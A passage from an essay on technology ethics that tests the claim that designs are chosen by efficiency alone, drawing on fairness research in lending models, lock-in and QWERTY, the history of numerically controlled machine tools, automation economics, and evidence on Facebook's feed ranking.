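Green goes further and argues that trying to be neutral is itself conservative, because it helps keep things as they are. He is right about the effects of the engineers' work, but it is less clear whether each engineer deserves blame for them. Green himself warns against placing too much responsibility on engineers, and he doesn't want unelected experts to decide what streets are for. In *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), he adds that individual engineers usually have little power over a company's strategy. Executives can keep them from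 seeing what a project is for, and those who protest often resign or are replaced. "I'm just an engineer" is therefore a poor defence of the design, but it may be a fair reply from an engineer who had no say in the objective.

### Equally accurate models that treat people differently

Even when everyone agrees on the objective, several designs may meet it equally well. The best evidence comes from machine learning, where developers often pick whichever model makes the most accurate predictions. In *Model Multiplicity*, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) gave that name to cases in which models are equally accurate at a task but differ in their internal workings or their predictions. Two models might be right about the same share of loan applicants but disagree about which ones will repay. An applicant who is turned down could have got the loan if the lender had happened to train the other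 model.

Such differences can come from the choice of data, the type of model, or just the random numbers used to start training. They can also affect whole groups. Black and colleagues therefore argue that developers can often make a model fairer, or easier to understand, without losing accuracy. They say a developer who looks only at accuracy leaves all this to an arbitrary choice.

They also prove that models must become more alike as they approach the best possible predictor, which helps the defence. If prediction were nearly perfect, developers could fairly say that the facts had determined their model. In practice, models are far enough from perfect that they can differ widely, and more complex models can differ more even as they become more accurate. The proof also applies only once developers have chosen what to predict, and in the health care case the worst decision was choosing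 to predict costs.

*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) challenges the common assumption that each prediction problem has one solution, so that any fairer model must be less accurate. It concludes that companies which use algorithms in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for less discriminatory ones. Sceptics reply that one more try might always turn up a better model, so the search could go on for ever.

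In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) tested how much such a search can achieve. They drew samples of 3,000 records from public data on incomes, employment and mortgages, and for each sample trained 5,000 models with the same standard method. They then compared the models' accuracy and their disparate impact, which here means the gap between white people and everyone else in how often a model gives a favourable result. Disparate impact often varied by about 20% between the highest and lowest models, while accuracy almost always varied by less than 5%. The main exception was one method on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap could reduce accuracy by about 5%.

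They also worked out when a company may reasonably stop. Let *b* be the value that the company puts on reducing the gap by one unit, and *c* the cost of training another model. It should continue as long as

*b* × (expected reduction in the gap from one more model) > *c*.

The company can't know the expected reduction, but Hays and colleagues show how to calculate an upper limit on it from the models trained so far. In their experiments, after about 60 models, each additional one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. Training a model cost them about $0.00004, so a company with similar costs could hardly claim that it couldn't afford to look.

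Real lenders may find less variety than this because they often have hundreds of thousands of records or more, which makes training more expensive and probably makes the resulting models more alike. But Hays and colleagues retrained one type of model at a time, and *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) argues that developers can also find fairer options by comparing types. Although none of this research tested social feeds or workplace robots, it shows that a precise objective that everybody accepts can still leave a choice that matters to the people affected.

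The value *b* plays the same role here as the penalty in the three-feed example. Somebody has to decide how much a smaller gap is worth, and Hays and colleagues note that outsiders can infer something about a company's decision from the point at which it stops searching.

Sometimes the law partly determines whose losses count when a design is called efficient. US credit rules used to include an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, even unintentionally, if a less discriminatory one would have served its business just as well. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed this test. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives 21 July 2026 as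 the effective date and cautions that courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the law. The Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact are unchanged, according to KPMG (2026). The removal gave lenders one less legal reason to count the losses of the people they turn away, without making their models any more accurate.

### Designs that win because they got ahead

Even if one design is better than the others, people may end up with a different one. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), using a model of technologies with increasing returns, which become more useful to each person as more people adopt them.

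In the model, two technologies compete for users, who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the users naturally prefer the first technology and half prefer the second. Each technology also becomes a little more valuable with every user who adopts it, and each new user picks whichever is worth more to them when they arrive.

In an invented example, fans of technology A value it at 10 and technology B at 6, while fans of B value B at 10 and A at 8. Each earlier adopter adds 0.5 to a technology's value for everybody. At first, all users choose their favourite, and the lead moves back and forth depending on who happens to turn up. But if A gets 5 users ahead, its lead is worth 2.5 points, which is more than the 2 points by which B's fans prefer B, so they choose A too. From then on everybody chooses A and its lead grows. In the same way, everybody chooses B if it gets 9 users ahead, because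 its lead is then worth 4.5 points and A's fans prefer A by only 4.

A has a 9/14 chance, or about 64%, of reaching its winning lead first. So B wins about 36% of the time, although users would be better off on average if everyone adopted A. The contest ends after 45 users on average. Without the benefit from earlier adopters, early luck would average out and each technology would end up with about half of the market.

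The economist Paul David had already given a famous real example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The makers of early typewriters in the 1870s arranged the keys partly to stop the metal type bars from jamming. Typists learned that layout because offices had these machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. Better machines soon eliminated the jamming, but the layout stayed. In 1936 August Dvorak patented a rival layout, and David cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

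Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They argued that the Navy had run its trials badly and that Dvorak had probably been involved. In a more careful test for the US government in 1956, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout improved less than QWERTY typists who got more practice. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that early typewriter makers had competed with many different keyboards, so QWERTY had faced rivals before it won. They argued that if a rival had been much better, somebody could have made money by paying for the switch.

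QWERTY seems to be a poor example of a market choosing a bad design. That defends markets better than it supports the claim that the design we have is simply the efficient one. If several layouts are about equally good, efficiency can't explain why we have this one, and its history must be part of the reason. Arthur's model also still stands, since it shows what can happen under increasing returns and doesn't depend on keyboards. How often markets settle on a clearly worse design is still an open question.

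In a later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three kinds of case. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, people later regret the choice but could not have known better at the time. In the third, a better option was available and people knew about it. Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that the third kind is common, but it is the only one in which designers could be to blame for their choice.

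Lock-in also excuses some people more than others. Nobody could change the keyboard alone, because millions of typists had learned it and many companies made it. People may be unable to leave a social network while their friends are on it, but its owner can change the order of the feed for all of them at once, as Instagram did when it gave up its chronological feed.

### Feenberg on what technical criteria leave open

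The philosopher Andrew Feenberg makes the most general case against the efficiency claim. He holds that technical criteria underdetermine design, ruling out many options but usually leaving more than one that would work. Social groups with different interests then influence the choice among them. Perperidis (2024), in *Openness of Designs and Ethical Values*, explains that Feenberg calls the belief that technical criteria alone determine design an "illusion of rational necessity". Once a design is in use, people see a working machine and forget that anyone argued about how to design it.

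Feenberg's best example, in *Questioning Technology* (1999), is the steamboat boiler. In the first half of the nineteenth century, boiler explosions on American steamboats killed or injured thousands of people. Owners resisted regulation because safer boilers cost more. In 1852 Congress imposed safety standards, and stronger walls and safety valves became part of what engineers meant by a good boiler. The laws of physics were the same before and after 1852. The cheaper boiler had been efficient only by a measure that left out most of the harm explosions did to passengers.

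Perperidis relies more on the bridges that the planner Robert Moses built over Long Island's parkways. Moses is said to have made them too low for buses, to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beach. Scholars dispute this story, as Green acknowledges, but Feenberg's thesis doesn't depend on it. The boiler owners had no hidden motive and just wanted to save money.

People can also change what a technology is for after its designers have finished. Feenberg describes how the French telephone company introduced Minitel, a home terminal, in the early 1980s to give people access to information. Users turned it into a way to chat with strangers. A design that was efficient for looking up telephone numbers now had to serve a purpose its planners hadn't intended.

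Feenberg's examples show that technical criteria often leave a choice, but they can't show that this is always true or that the alternatives were always good. There is usually more than one way to build something if cost doesn't matter. A defender of the efficiency claim can accept Feenberg's whole history and still say that, in a particular case, the other designs were much worse.

### When the efficiency claim is true

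Sometimes one design is worse than another on every count. Suppose the social network also tested a feed that held people for 50 minutes and left 45% of them with regrets. Feeds A and B each hold people longer and leave fewer with regrets, so no penalty could make this feed the best. The company can reject it without a moral theory. This judgment still depends on the list of things that count, since someone who thinks people should spend less time on their phones would not treat the extra minutes as an advantage. But often nobody seriously disputes the list, as when one bridge costs more, carries less and collapses sooner than another.

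Physical limits can also leave designers without a choice. Aluminium bonds so strongly to oxygen that smelting it always takes a great deal of energy. The designers of a smelter are not to blame for its high energy needs, though they may be to blame if they use a dirty power source when a clean one is available.

Market pressure is a harder case because a company that ignores what customers and investors reward may go out of business, and then its better design helps nobody. *Technology Ethics in Action* notes that the share prices of Facebook and Twitter fell sharply after efforts to improve privacy and curb disinformation. Those falls are evidence of real pressure, but both companies survived. A company that uses the market as an excuse has to show how much money it could afford to lose.

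Suppose the company with the three feeds needs the average user to spend 50 minutes a day to cover its costs. Competition has ruled out feed C, which would ruin the company, but it can still choose between A and B, so the moral question remains open. It would have to choose A to stay in business only if it needed more than 54 minutes. Companies with large profits usually have a choice of viable designs, while small ones with strong rivals are more often left with only one. The closer a company is to failure, the more its plea resembles that of Erin Kelly's thief with a sick child.

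The efficiency claim is true when people have good reason to accept the objective, the time span and the list of costs, the designers have made a reasonable search, and one design is still clearly the best. Then nobody can fairly blame the designers for preferring it to the alternatives. If the goal was also good, they have a justification and don't need an excuse.

If the goal was bad, the claim excuses very little. A chemist who makes poison gas by the only efficient method still has to answer for making it. Similarly, a company that could survive only with feed A may truthfully say it had no other feed to offer, but it still has to defend staying in the business.

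The claim excuses some people in a company more than others. If a manager sets the penalty at zero and tells an engineer to find the feed with the highest score, the engineer who reports that it is A has calculated correctly and has some excuse for the result. The manager doesn't have that excuse, because the zero didn't come from a calculation.

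## Automation: how much of its course was chosen

In the late 1940s American engineers had two ways to automate machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. One recorded a skilled worker's movements, and the other replaced them with calculated instructions. The second took over the industry. The historian David Noble argued in *Social choice in machine design* (1979), and at length in *Forces of Production* (1984, reissued in 2011), that people with money and power chose it and that its technical merits do not explain its success.

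### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Until then a machinist worked the tool with cranks and levers and judged the cut by eye, ear and touch. A car factory could automate by building a machine that made the same part for years, but most machine shops made small batches of many different parts. They needed a tool that could run by itself and still switch from one part to the next. The answer was to put the instructions on a tape. Engineers already knew roughly how to build controls that could follow one, having developed similar controls for aiming guns during the war, but getting the right instructions onto the tape was harder.

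With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while a recorder stored the tool's movements on magnetic tape. Playing the tape made the tool repeat them. Lowell Holmes and Lawrence Peaslee demonstrated such a system at General Electric (GE) in 1947, and it reproduced the movements to within a thousandth of an inch. Kurt Vonnegut, then a publicist at GE, based his novel *Player Piano* on the project.

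With numerical control, a programmer in an office turned the blueprint into a mathematical description of the part, worked out the cutter's path, and broke it down into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions on tape. The machinist had no role in preparing the tape. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949. He hired engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop it, and they demonstrated a working machine in 1952.

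Both groups wanted to save labour. Holmes's boss called record-playback a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", and GE expected cheaper, less skilled operators to run the tapes. The methods differed in who made the tape. With record-playback, a machinist made it, and every new part needed a new tape, so a shop would go on needing machinists, and their unions could claim the work. Erik Christenson, a consultant to the British unions, found six record-playback machines in use in Britain in 1968. The machinists who ran them had kept control of the work and their old rate of pay.

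Some kind of automatic machine tool was probably coming whatever any of these people did. Lloyd Sponaugle applied for a patent on a recording method in 1944, and Leif Eric de Neergaard applied for another in 1945. The Canadian inventor Eric Leaver demonstrated a system in the same year as GE. Not all of this work was independent, since GE's engineers used de Neergaard's method and Holmes was inspired by a magazine article Leaver co-wrote. Even so, many people were working on the same problem within a few years.

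### Who paid, and what they wanted

GE developed record-playback at its own expense. Holmes recalled that his team spent "a bundle of money" on the first phase and had none left to finish. GE moved him to other work around 1950.

The armed forces spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, but by 1953 only one machine-tool builder, Giddings and Lewis, had put its own money into the technology. In 1955 the Air Force switched $100 million of orders from an older kind of control to numerical control. It also paid to buy, install and maintain more than a hundred of the new machines in its suppliers' factories. After that the other builders joined in.

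The Air Force wanted parts for faster aircraft and programs that it could move between factories in a war. It therefore backed APT, a programming language that could guide a cutter along five axes at once (three directions of movement and two of tilt). APT needed large computers and programmers with mathematical training. Many aircraft companies already had simpler languages that suited them, but senior managers imposed APT because the Air Force paid the companies' costs plus a profit. According to Noble, this held back simpler languages for a decade, and shops that could not afford APT lost military work.

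Some people in the Air Force disagreed. Thomas Edwards, who monitored the MIT project for it, argued in 1951 that recording was a cheaper way to control most machine tools because it did not need a fast computer. He asked to work on recording full-time. The engineers at MIT insisted on calculated instructions, and the Air Force had already invested heavily in their work, including a computer for air defence. A colleague Edwards had convinced remembered him as "just a voice in the wilderness", and Edwards eventually left in frustration.

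Managers wanted control over the pace of work, which machinists often slowed on purpose to protect their piece rates or make the work last. GE's project began soon after a machinist-led strike in 1946, the biggest in the company's history. Holmes's team did not tell the union about the project. When GE demonstrated the system, an engineer from a leading tool builder objected that he wanted a machine that would "do what I say, not what I do". Earl Troup, who worked at GE on both technologies, told Noble that machinists still controlled speed and output with record-playback, while numerical control gave that power to management.

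Most of this testimony comes from interviews some thirty years later. It is good evidence that managers had this motive, but not of how much it mattered. Noble's own research also found more ordinary reasons for the failure of record-playback. Holmes's system contained about two hundred electronic tubes, and his team had trouble stopping and restarting a recording. GE offered it only to tool builders, so the small shops that might have wanted it never heard of it. Warner and Swasey, another tool builder, introduced a lathe in 1957 that operators could program on the shop floor. The company dropped the idea partly because its managers doubted it could service the electronics.

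### What numerical control could do that record-playback could not

Noble's critics can argue that numerical control could do more than record-playback. The textbook *Numerical Control Programming* explains that jet engines made combat aircraft faster, which put more stress on their frames, so the parts needed more complicated shapes. No machinist could guide a cutter along five axes at once by hand, so record-playback would have had no movements to record. Noble conceded in 1979 that record-playback could not do the four-axis and five-axis work the Air Force specified. He also conceded that numerical control promised larger savings on templates and on the devices that hold a part in place. Some of his fellow historians wanted him to give such reasons more weight. The obituary *David F. Noble* (2011) recalls that Merritt Roe Smith admired the book but complained that it neglected economic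 explanations, and that David Brody called its approach dogmatic.

The objection explains well why aircraft makers got numerical control, but not why almost everyone else did. Noble estimates that machinists could do more than 90% of metalworking jobs by hand, and record-playback could have repeated all of those. Even if his estimate is too high, the two methods could have coexisted, with calculated tapes for wings and recorded ones for ordinary shops. Recording was practical enough to remain the main way of programming industrial robots into the 1980s.

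Even the technical limit is a little less clear than it looks. In 1951 Lockheed asked for a machine that could shape aircraft skins along five axes. Edwards's office thought numerical control was not ready, and Giddings and Lewis won the contract with a record-playback design. The machine would follow a physical template once, then repeat the movements from tape at higher speed. But Giddings and Lewis switched to calculated tapes before regular production began, so nobody found out whether the original plan would have worked.

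Small shops did eventually take up numerical control. In The New York Review of Books in 1984, B. Kuttner, a businessman in the field, wrote that it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts and that he had never seen a shop adopt it successfully without an experienced machinist in charge. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than a hundred employees owned 60% of the numerically controlled machines. He added that small shops were catching up as prices fell. Kuttner's experience is decent evidence that numerical control had become a good tool for small shops. But companies and the government had by then spent thirty years improving it and very little time on its rival, so we can't infer from its usefulness in 1984 which would have served those shops better with equal investment.

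Numerical control also took different forms in different countries. American builders mostly followed the Air Force and MIT in using controls that constantly measured the tool's position and corrected it. Albert Thomas, an inventor from Virginia, offered a cheaper system whose motors were accurate enough not to need this correction, but he couldn't sell it. By 1972, 90% of Japanese machines used that simpler design.

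### The same machines in Massachusetts and Norway

By the late 1970s many machine tools had small computers attached, which let operators edit a program at the machine. Noble compared how GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, and a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, used this ability. The two factories had about the same number of workers, similar products and the same types of machine.

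At Lynn only supervisors and programmers could edit the programs, and managers often locked the controls. If a program failed at night, when the programmers had gone home, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At Kongsberg all the operators learned programming. They changed the order of the cuts or rewrote whole sections to suit themselves, then saved the corrected version once a programmer had approved it. One programmer told Noble that he didn't mind, because the operator had to make the part and knew the machine best.

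This difference came from the union's power and Norwegian law, not from the machines. The metalworkers' union was strong in Kongsberg, and in 1971 it had hired a government computing centre to study the new technology. It created the post of "data shop steward", a worker whose job was to examine every new system, and won agreements that gave it a say in choosing them. The law also gave unions a right to information. Noble says the arrangement was unusual even in Norway. The comparison is too small to show which factory produced more cheaply, but it shows that both ways of working were possible with the same equipment.

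American managers still got less control than they had hoped for. Tools wore down and castings varied, so operators had to keep stepping in, and the dials that let them make adjustments also let them slow the machine down. Noble often found the dials set at 70% or 80% of the programmed speed. Some managers had programs written to run at 130% to make up for it.

Over the longer run, computerized machine tools did replace workers. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* compares industries by how well their existing tools suited computer control. Between 1970 and 2010, industries with more suitable tools increased output per worker and cut production jobs. Workers in the affected places moved from metalworking into other kinds of manufacturing, and some went back to school. Union members were shielded from the job losses. This fits what happened at Kongsberg,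 although union members may have differed from other workers in other ways.

### Automation that saves little

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have a theory of when automation hurts workers. They treat production as a set of tasks, and automation as machines taking over tasks that people used to do. The displacement effect is the direct fall in demand for labour when employers no longer need people for those tasks. The productivity effect raises demand for labour. If the machine makes the product cheaper, customers buy more of it or have more to spend on other things, and employers need more people for the remaining tasks.

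The result for workers depends largely on whether automation's displacement effect or its productivity effect is larger, though employers may also invent new tasks for people. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is just good enough to replace workers but saves little money. It has the full displacement effect and hardly any productivity effect.

In an invented example, ten workers earn $40,000 a year each, $400,000 in all. A machine that does their work for $390,000 a year saves $10,000. Even if the employer's customers spent all of that on other people's labour, it would pay for only a quarter of one job. A much better machine that costs $150,000 a year saves $250,000, enough for about six jobs elsewhere. Neither job estimate counts the people who build and service the machines. An employer who cares only about cost would replace the workers with either machine.

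If the company started with fifty workers and kept production the same, either machine would raise output per worker by 25%. So the rise in output per worker that followed computerized machine tools doesn't show whether they saved a lot of money or only a little.

Taxes can make a machine pay even when it costs more than the workers. Let *W* be the cost of the workers before tax and *M* the cost of the machine, with *a* the tax rate on wages and *k* the rate on machines. The employer automates if

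*M* × (1 + *k*) < *W* × (1 + *a*).

Suppose a machine costs $420,000 and the workers it would replace cost $400,000. Without taxes, the employer would keep the workers. With a tax of 25% on wages and 5% on machines, the workers cost $500,000 and the machine $441,000, so the employer saves $59,000 by replacing them. At these rates, replacing the workers saves money as long as the machine costs less than about 19% more than they do before tax (1.25 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.19). If the two rates were equal, it would save money only if the machine cost less than the workers.

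Whether the public loses depends on what happens to the workers. If they stay out of work, the government loses $100,000 in tax on wages and gains $21,000 on the machine. The employer's $59,000 then costs the government $79,000, not counting what the workers lose. If they soon find equally well-paid jobs, the government keeps the tax on their wages and there is a real gain. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera argued in 2020 that the US tax code encourages too much automation because it taxes labour much more heavily than equipment and software.

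A subsidy works like a negative tax. When the Air Force paid the whole price of a machine, *k* was −100%, and the machine would have been worth having whatever it cost. The spread of numerical control in the 1950s is therefore weak evidence that it was efficient, because the factories that took the first machines had hardly any reason to ask whether it was.

AI companies have not yet converged on one kind of automation. In 2025 Mechanize was working towards the full automation of jobs, while Luke Drago's company, Workshop Labs, was trying to build AI models that learn from one person's knowledge and help that person compete. Both could draw on much the same research, but their founders chose opposite aims. A defender of the efficiency claim could say that the events described above happened under a military budget, and that companies spending their own money will converge eventually. The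 existence of these two startups doesn't show that both products will last, because a startup can survive for years on investors' money.

### Whether full automation must win

Barnett and colleagues think that in the long run only AI products that replace workers will survive. They grant that AI will assist workers in the short run, but they think this is only because its abilities are still limited.

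Their example of cleaning rooms is more convincing with invented prices. Suppose a cleaner earns $20 an hour and takes half an hour to clean a room, so each room costs $10 in wages. A better vacuum might cut the time to fifteen minutes and the wages to $5. But as long as someone has to be in the room, the cost can't fall below that person's pay. A robot that works alone has no such minimum. Once it can clean a room equally well for less than $5, a hotel has a reason to buy it, and if demand doubles, the hotel can buy twice as many.

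A society that built only tools that assist people might still end up close to full automation. If engineers kept improving the vacuum until a cleaner needed only one minute per room, the vacuum would be doing nearly all the work.

The argument assumes that the machine will eventually do the whole job as well as a person, that it will keep getting cheaper, and that the buyer cares only about the result. The last assumption is safe for hotel rooms but less certain for teaching or nursing, where people may want a person there. A cleaner who accepts lower wages can compete for longer, unless the wages needed to compete fall below what a person can live on. According to Drago, Barnett himself guessed in early 2025 that there was about a one in three chance of wages crashing below subsistence level within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred.

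Drago replies that assisting tools may have an advantage, because there are many more individuals who want help with their work than companies that want to replace their staff. More customers would give the makers more feedback, so their products would improve faster. He wrote this in 2025, when AI agents were much less reliable than they are now, and he admits that he can't guarantee success. He also thinks there is a deadline, since people who have lost their jobs can't pay for tools. His reply is a reason to expect assisting tools to do well for a while, but it doesn't refute the argument about the long run, which looks sound for work where only the result matters.

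But the long run can be far off. In the hotel example, a tax on robots or a subsidy for tools could change when robots become cheaper, and ten more years of work matter a great deal to a 55-year-old cleaner. Funders also affect the pace. Drago points out that OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return.

The argument also implies very little about safety. A robot that works alone can have an emergency stop, and its maker can test it for a month or three years before selling it. Competition may push makers towards the shorter test, but not if a law requires all of them to do the longer one. The cost of cleaning a room also does not determine who owns the robots, which could belong to the hotel, the company that built them or a cooperative of former cleaners.

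Whether displaced workers will be compensated is open in the same way. The founders of Mechanize expect people to live well without wages, because governments already redistribute income on a large scale and owners of capital have not been able to stop them. Drago answers that many states that depend on oil revenue, and so have little need of their people's labour, do not share the money. Barnett has also acknowledged that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. These forecasts are about what governments will do, and an engineer could correctly predict that machines will do all the work without knowing whether anyone will pay the people they replace.

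### What was open, and to whom

Nobody in Noble's history could have prevented automatic machine tools. Too many people were working on them, and computers were improving for other reasons. But the Air Force did influence when numerical control arrived. Without its 1955 orders, builders would probably have waited until computers were cheaper.

The form of automation could be chosen for about ten years, mostly by funders and senior managers. Engineers had a say if they had a powerful institution behind them. Those at MIT helped to persuade the Air Force, but Holmes, Edwards and Thomas argued unsuccessfully for something simpler. The terms of use could be changed for much longer. Managers at Lynn could have unlocked the controls at any time in the 1970s, and a union with legislation behind it could win the same change in Norway. Legislators can still change the taxes that make a machine cheaper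 than a worker.

So inevitability is a better excuse for some people than for others. An engineer who joined a numerical control project in 1956 could truthfully say that it would go ahead without him. The officials who had placed the orders a year earlier could not, because their orders were the main reason it was going ahead. None of them could use inevitability to explain why an operator at Lynn was not allowed to correct a faulty program.

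## Social networks: which features were chosen, and how courts have judged the choice

Automatic machine tools had only a handful of early developers, but online social networks had dozens. In 1997 SixDegrees let people list their friends. Cyworld opened in South Korea two years later, and Friendster, MySpace and Google's Orkut were running before Zuckerberg launched Facebook in February 2004. MySpace's founders had used Friendster and wanted to improve on it, so these efforts were not fully independent. But servers were cheap, millions of people were online, and a small team could build such a site in weeks. If Zuckerberg had never started Facebook, his fellow students would almost certainly have joined some other network within a year or two.

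So step 1 of the numbered argument is about right for online networks of some kind, and camera phones made photo sharing nearly as certain. But critics and plaintiffs mostly object to ranked feeds, endless scrolling, autoplaying videos, public like counts, and notifications. Cheap computing made all of these possible, but someone still had to decide to add each one.

### Features that somebody added

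Aza Raskin, an interface designer, developed infinite scroll in 2006. It loads more material as the reader nears the bottom of a page, so there is no "next page" link to click. Raskin has since said he regrets it. The idea was simple enough that another designer would probably have had it soon, but companies still choose whether to use it. Google added continuous scrolling to its desktop search results in 2022 and removed it in 2024, saying that pages would load faster and that the feature had not made people much more satisfied.

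In 2007, Facebook's staff proposed a button for approving of posts, and Zuckerberg rejected it several times before launching the like button in 2009. Showing everyone the number of likes was a separate choice. Instagram began testing hidden counts in 2019 and gave all users the option in 2021. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal published that year, hiding the counts did not measurably improve teenagers' well-being. Public counts may therefore not have been very harmful.

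Autoplay is a default that a company can switch on or off with the same code. Notifications are nearly as easy to change, and sending more of them doesn't necessarily serve the company's interest. In 2022, Meta's data scientists described a long test in which Facebook sent some people far fewer notifications. Those people visited less at first, but after about a year the loss had turned into a gain.

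Engagement ranking is the feature most plausibly described as a product of computing power, because a company has to predict how each user will respond to thousands of posts. It also addressed a real problem, the missed posts that Mosseri described. But other networks have chosen differently. Mastodon shows posts in chronological order, and Bluesky lets people choose among feeds built by different developers.

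A defender can fairly answer that both are tiny compared with Instagram. That is some evidence that competition favours engagement ranking, but it is weak because people also stay on Instagram for their friends. Evidence of what large networks gave up when they changed their ranking would be more useful, and one such change is unusually well documented.

### Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

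In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would reorder its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that people feel better when they use social media to keep in touch than when they passively read or watch. He warned investors and users that people would probably spend less time on the site.

Another motive was declining engagement. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of internal documents to the press and to US regulators. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz used them in The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021) to report that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

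Engineers turned "meaningful" into a score. A like was worth one point. Reactions, such as the heart or the angry face, and reshares without text were worth five. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. The system adjusted the points according to how close the two people were.

An invented example shows what these weights do. Suppose that a holiday photo would get 300 likes and 5 long comments, and that a post attacking a politician would get 50 likes, 20 angry reactions and 25 long comments. (The real system used predictions for each user and many other signals.) If every response counted for one point, the photo would win by 305 to 95. With Facebook's weights,

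photo: 300 × 1 + 5 × 30 = 450

attack: 50 × 1 + 20 × 5 + 25 × 30 = 900.

If *c* is the weight of a long comment and the other weights stay the same, the attack scores higher whenever 150 + 25*c* is greater than 300 + 5*c*, or when *c* is above 7.5. Someone chose the weight of 30, just as someone chose the penalty for regret in the example of the three feeds.

Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, soon wrote to warn Facebook that divisive posts were now doing best. European political parties told Facebook's researchers that they had become more negative because the feed rewarded negativity. One Polish party's team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Facebook's own data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, and found that misinformation and violent material were unusually common among reshared posts.

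As a remedy, the staff proposed removing the extra weight that the system gave to posts predicted to set off long chains of reshares and comments. Facebook did this for political and health posts in the spring of 2020. When a team suggested going further, one of its leaders reported that Zuckerberg was reluctant to apply the change broadly and would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI, short for meaningful social interactions, was the score that the company was maximising. Zuckerberg therefore knew of a less harmful option and would accept it only if any loss in that score was small.

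Facebook had reasonable arguments in its defence. Lars Backstrom, one of its vice presidents of engineering, told the newspaper that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation. The company also pointed out that political division in the United States had been growing for decades before it existed. Haugen was a critic who chose which documents to copy, and the researchers' warnings did not amount to proof. But whether the researchers were right hardly matters for the efficiency claim, because the documents record several workable designs, an argument about them among people who understood the differences, and a decision by someone with the power to make it.

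The angry face is a simpler case, which Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021). In 2017 Facebook began giving reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts which drew many angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero in September 2020. People then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and they used Facebook as much as before. The feed Facebook had run for about three years therefore seems to have been worse for users and no better for the company.

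### Experiments that changed the order of the feed

Internal documents can show that people chose a ranking, but experiments are better evidence of how much the choice matters. Guess and colleagues (2023) ran the largest such experiment, with Meta's cooperation, and reported it in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* They recruited 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw a chronological feed while the rest kept the ranked one.

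People with the ranked Facebook feed spent 73% more time on the site than the average American user, compared with 37% more for people with the chronological feed. The chronological feed thus cut time on Facebook by about a fifth (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79), and it cut time on Instagram by about a tenth. On both networks, people with the chronological feed saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less abusive language. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on how polarised people were, what they knew about politics, or how they felt about the other party.

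This is good evidence that switching one person to a chronological feed for three months has little effect on their politics. It is weaker evidence about switching everybody, because the participants' friends and the politicians they followed were still writing for the ranked feed. Bagchi and colleagues, in a 2024 letter to the journal *Science*, added that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed in the experiment probably contained less misinformation than usual.

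Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted. In February 2023 they collected the posts that 806 users were shown in the ranked feed and those they would have seen in chronological order. The users rated both sets without knowing which was which. Of the political posts in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger and 46% attacked the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said the ranked political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those posts to the chronological ones.

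Their answers cast doubt on the usual defence that engagement ranking gives people what they like. People click on things they would rather not see, so a company has to choose whether to rank by clicks or by stated preferences. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found an even wider gap among young adults. Feeds based on what they said they wanted resembled the engagement feed less than a random ordering did. But Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference, while it reduced hostility, might show users more of what they already agree with.

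In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) made a much narrower change to test whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party (affective polarization). Academics can't normally alter a commercial feed, so the team wrote a browser extension that reordered each participant's X (formerly Twitter) feed on their own computer. A language model checked each post for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence and hatred of the other party, and the extension moved the worst posts up or down.

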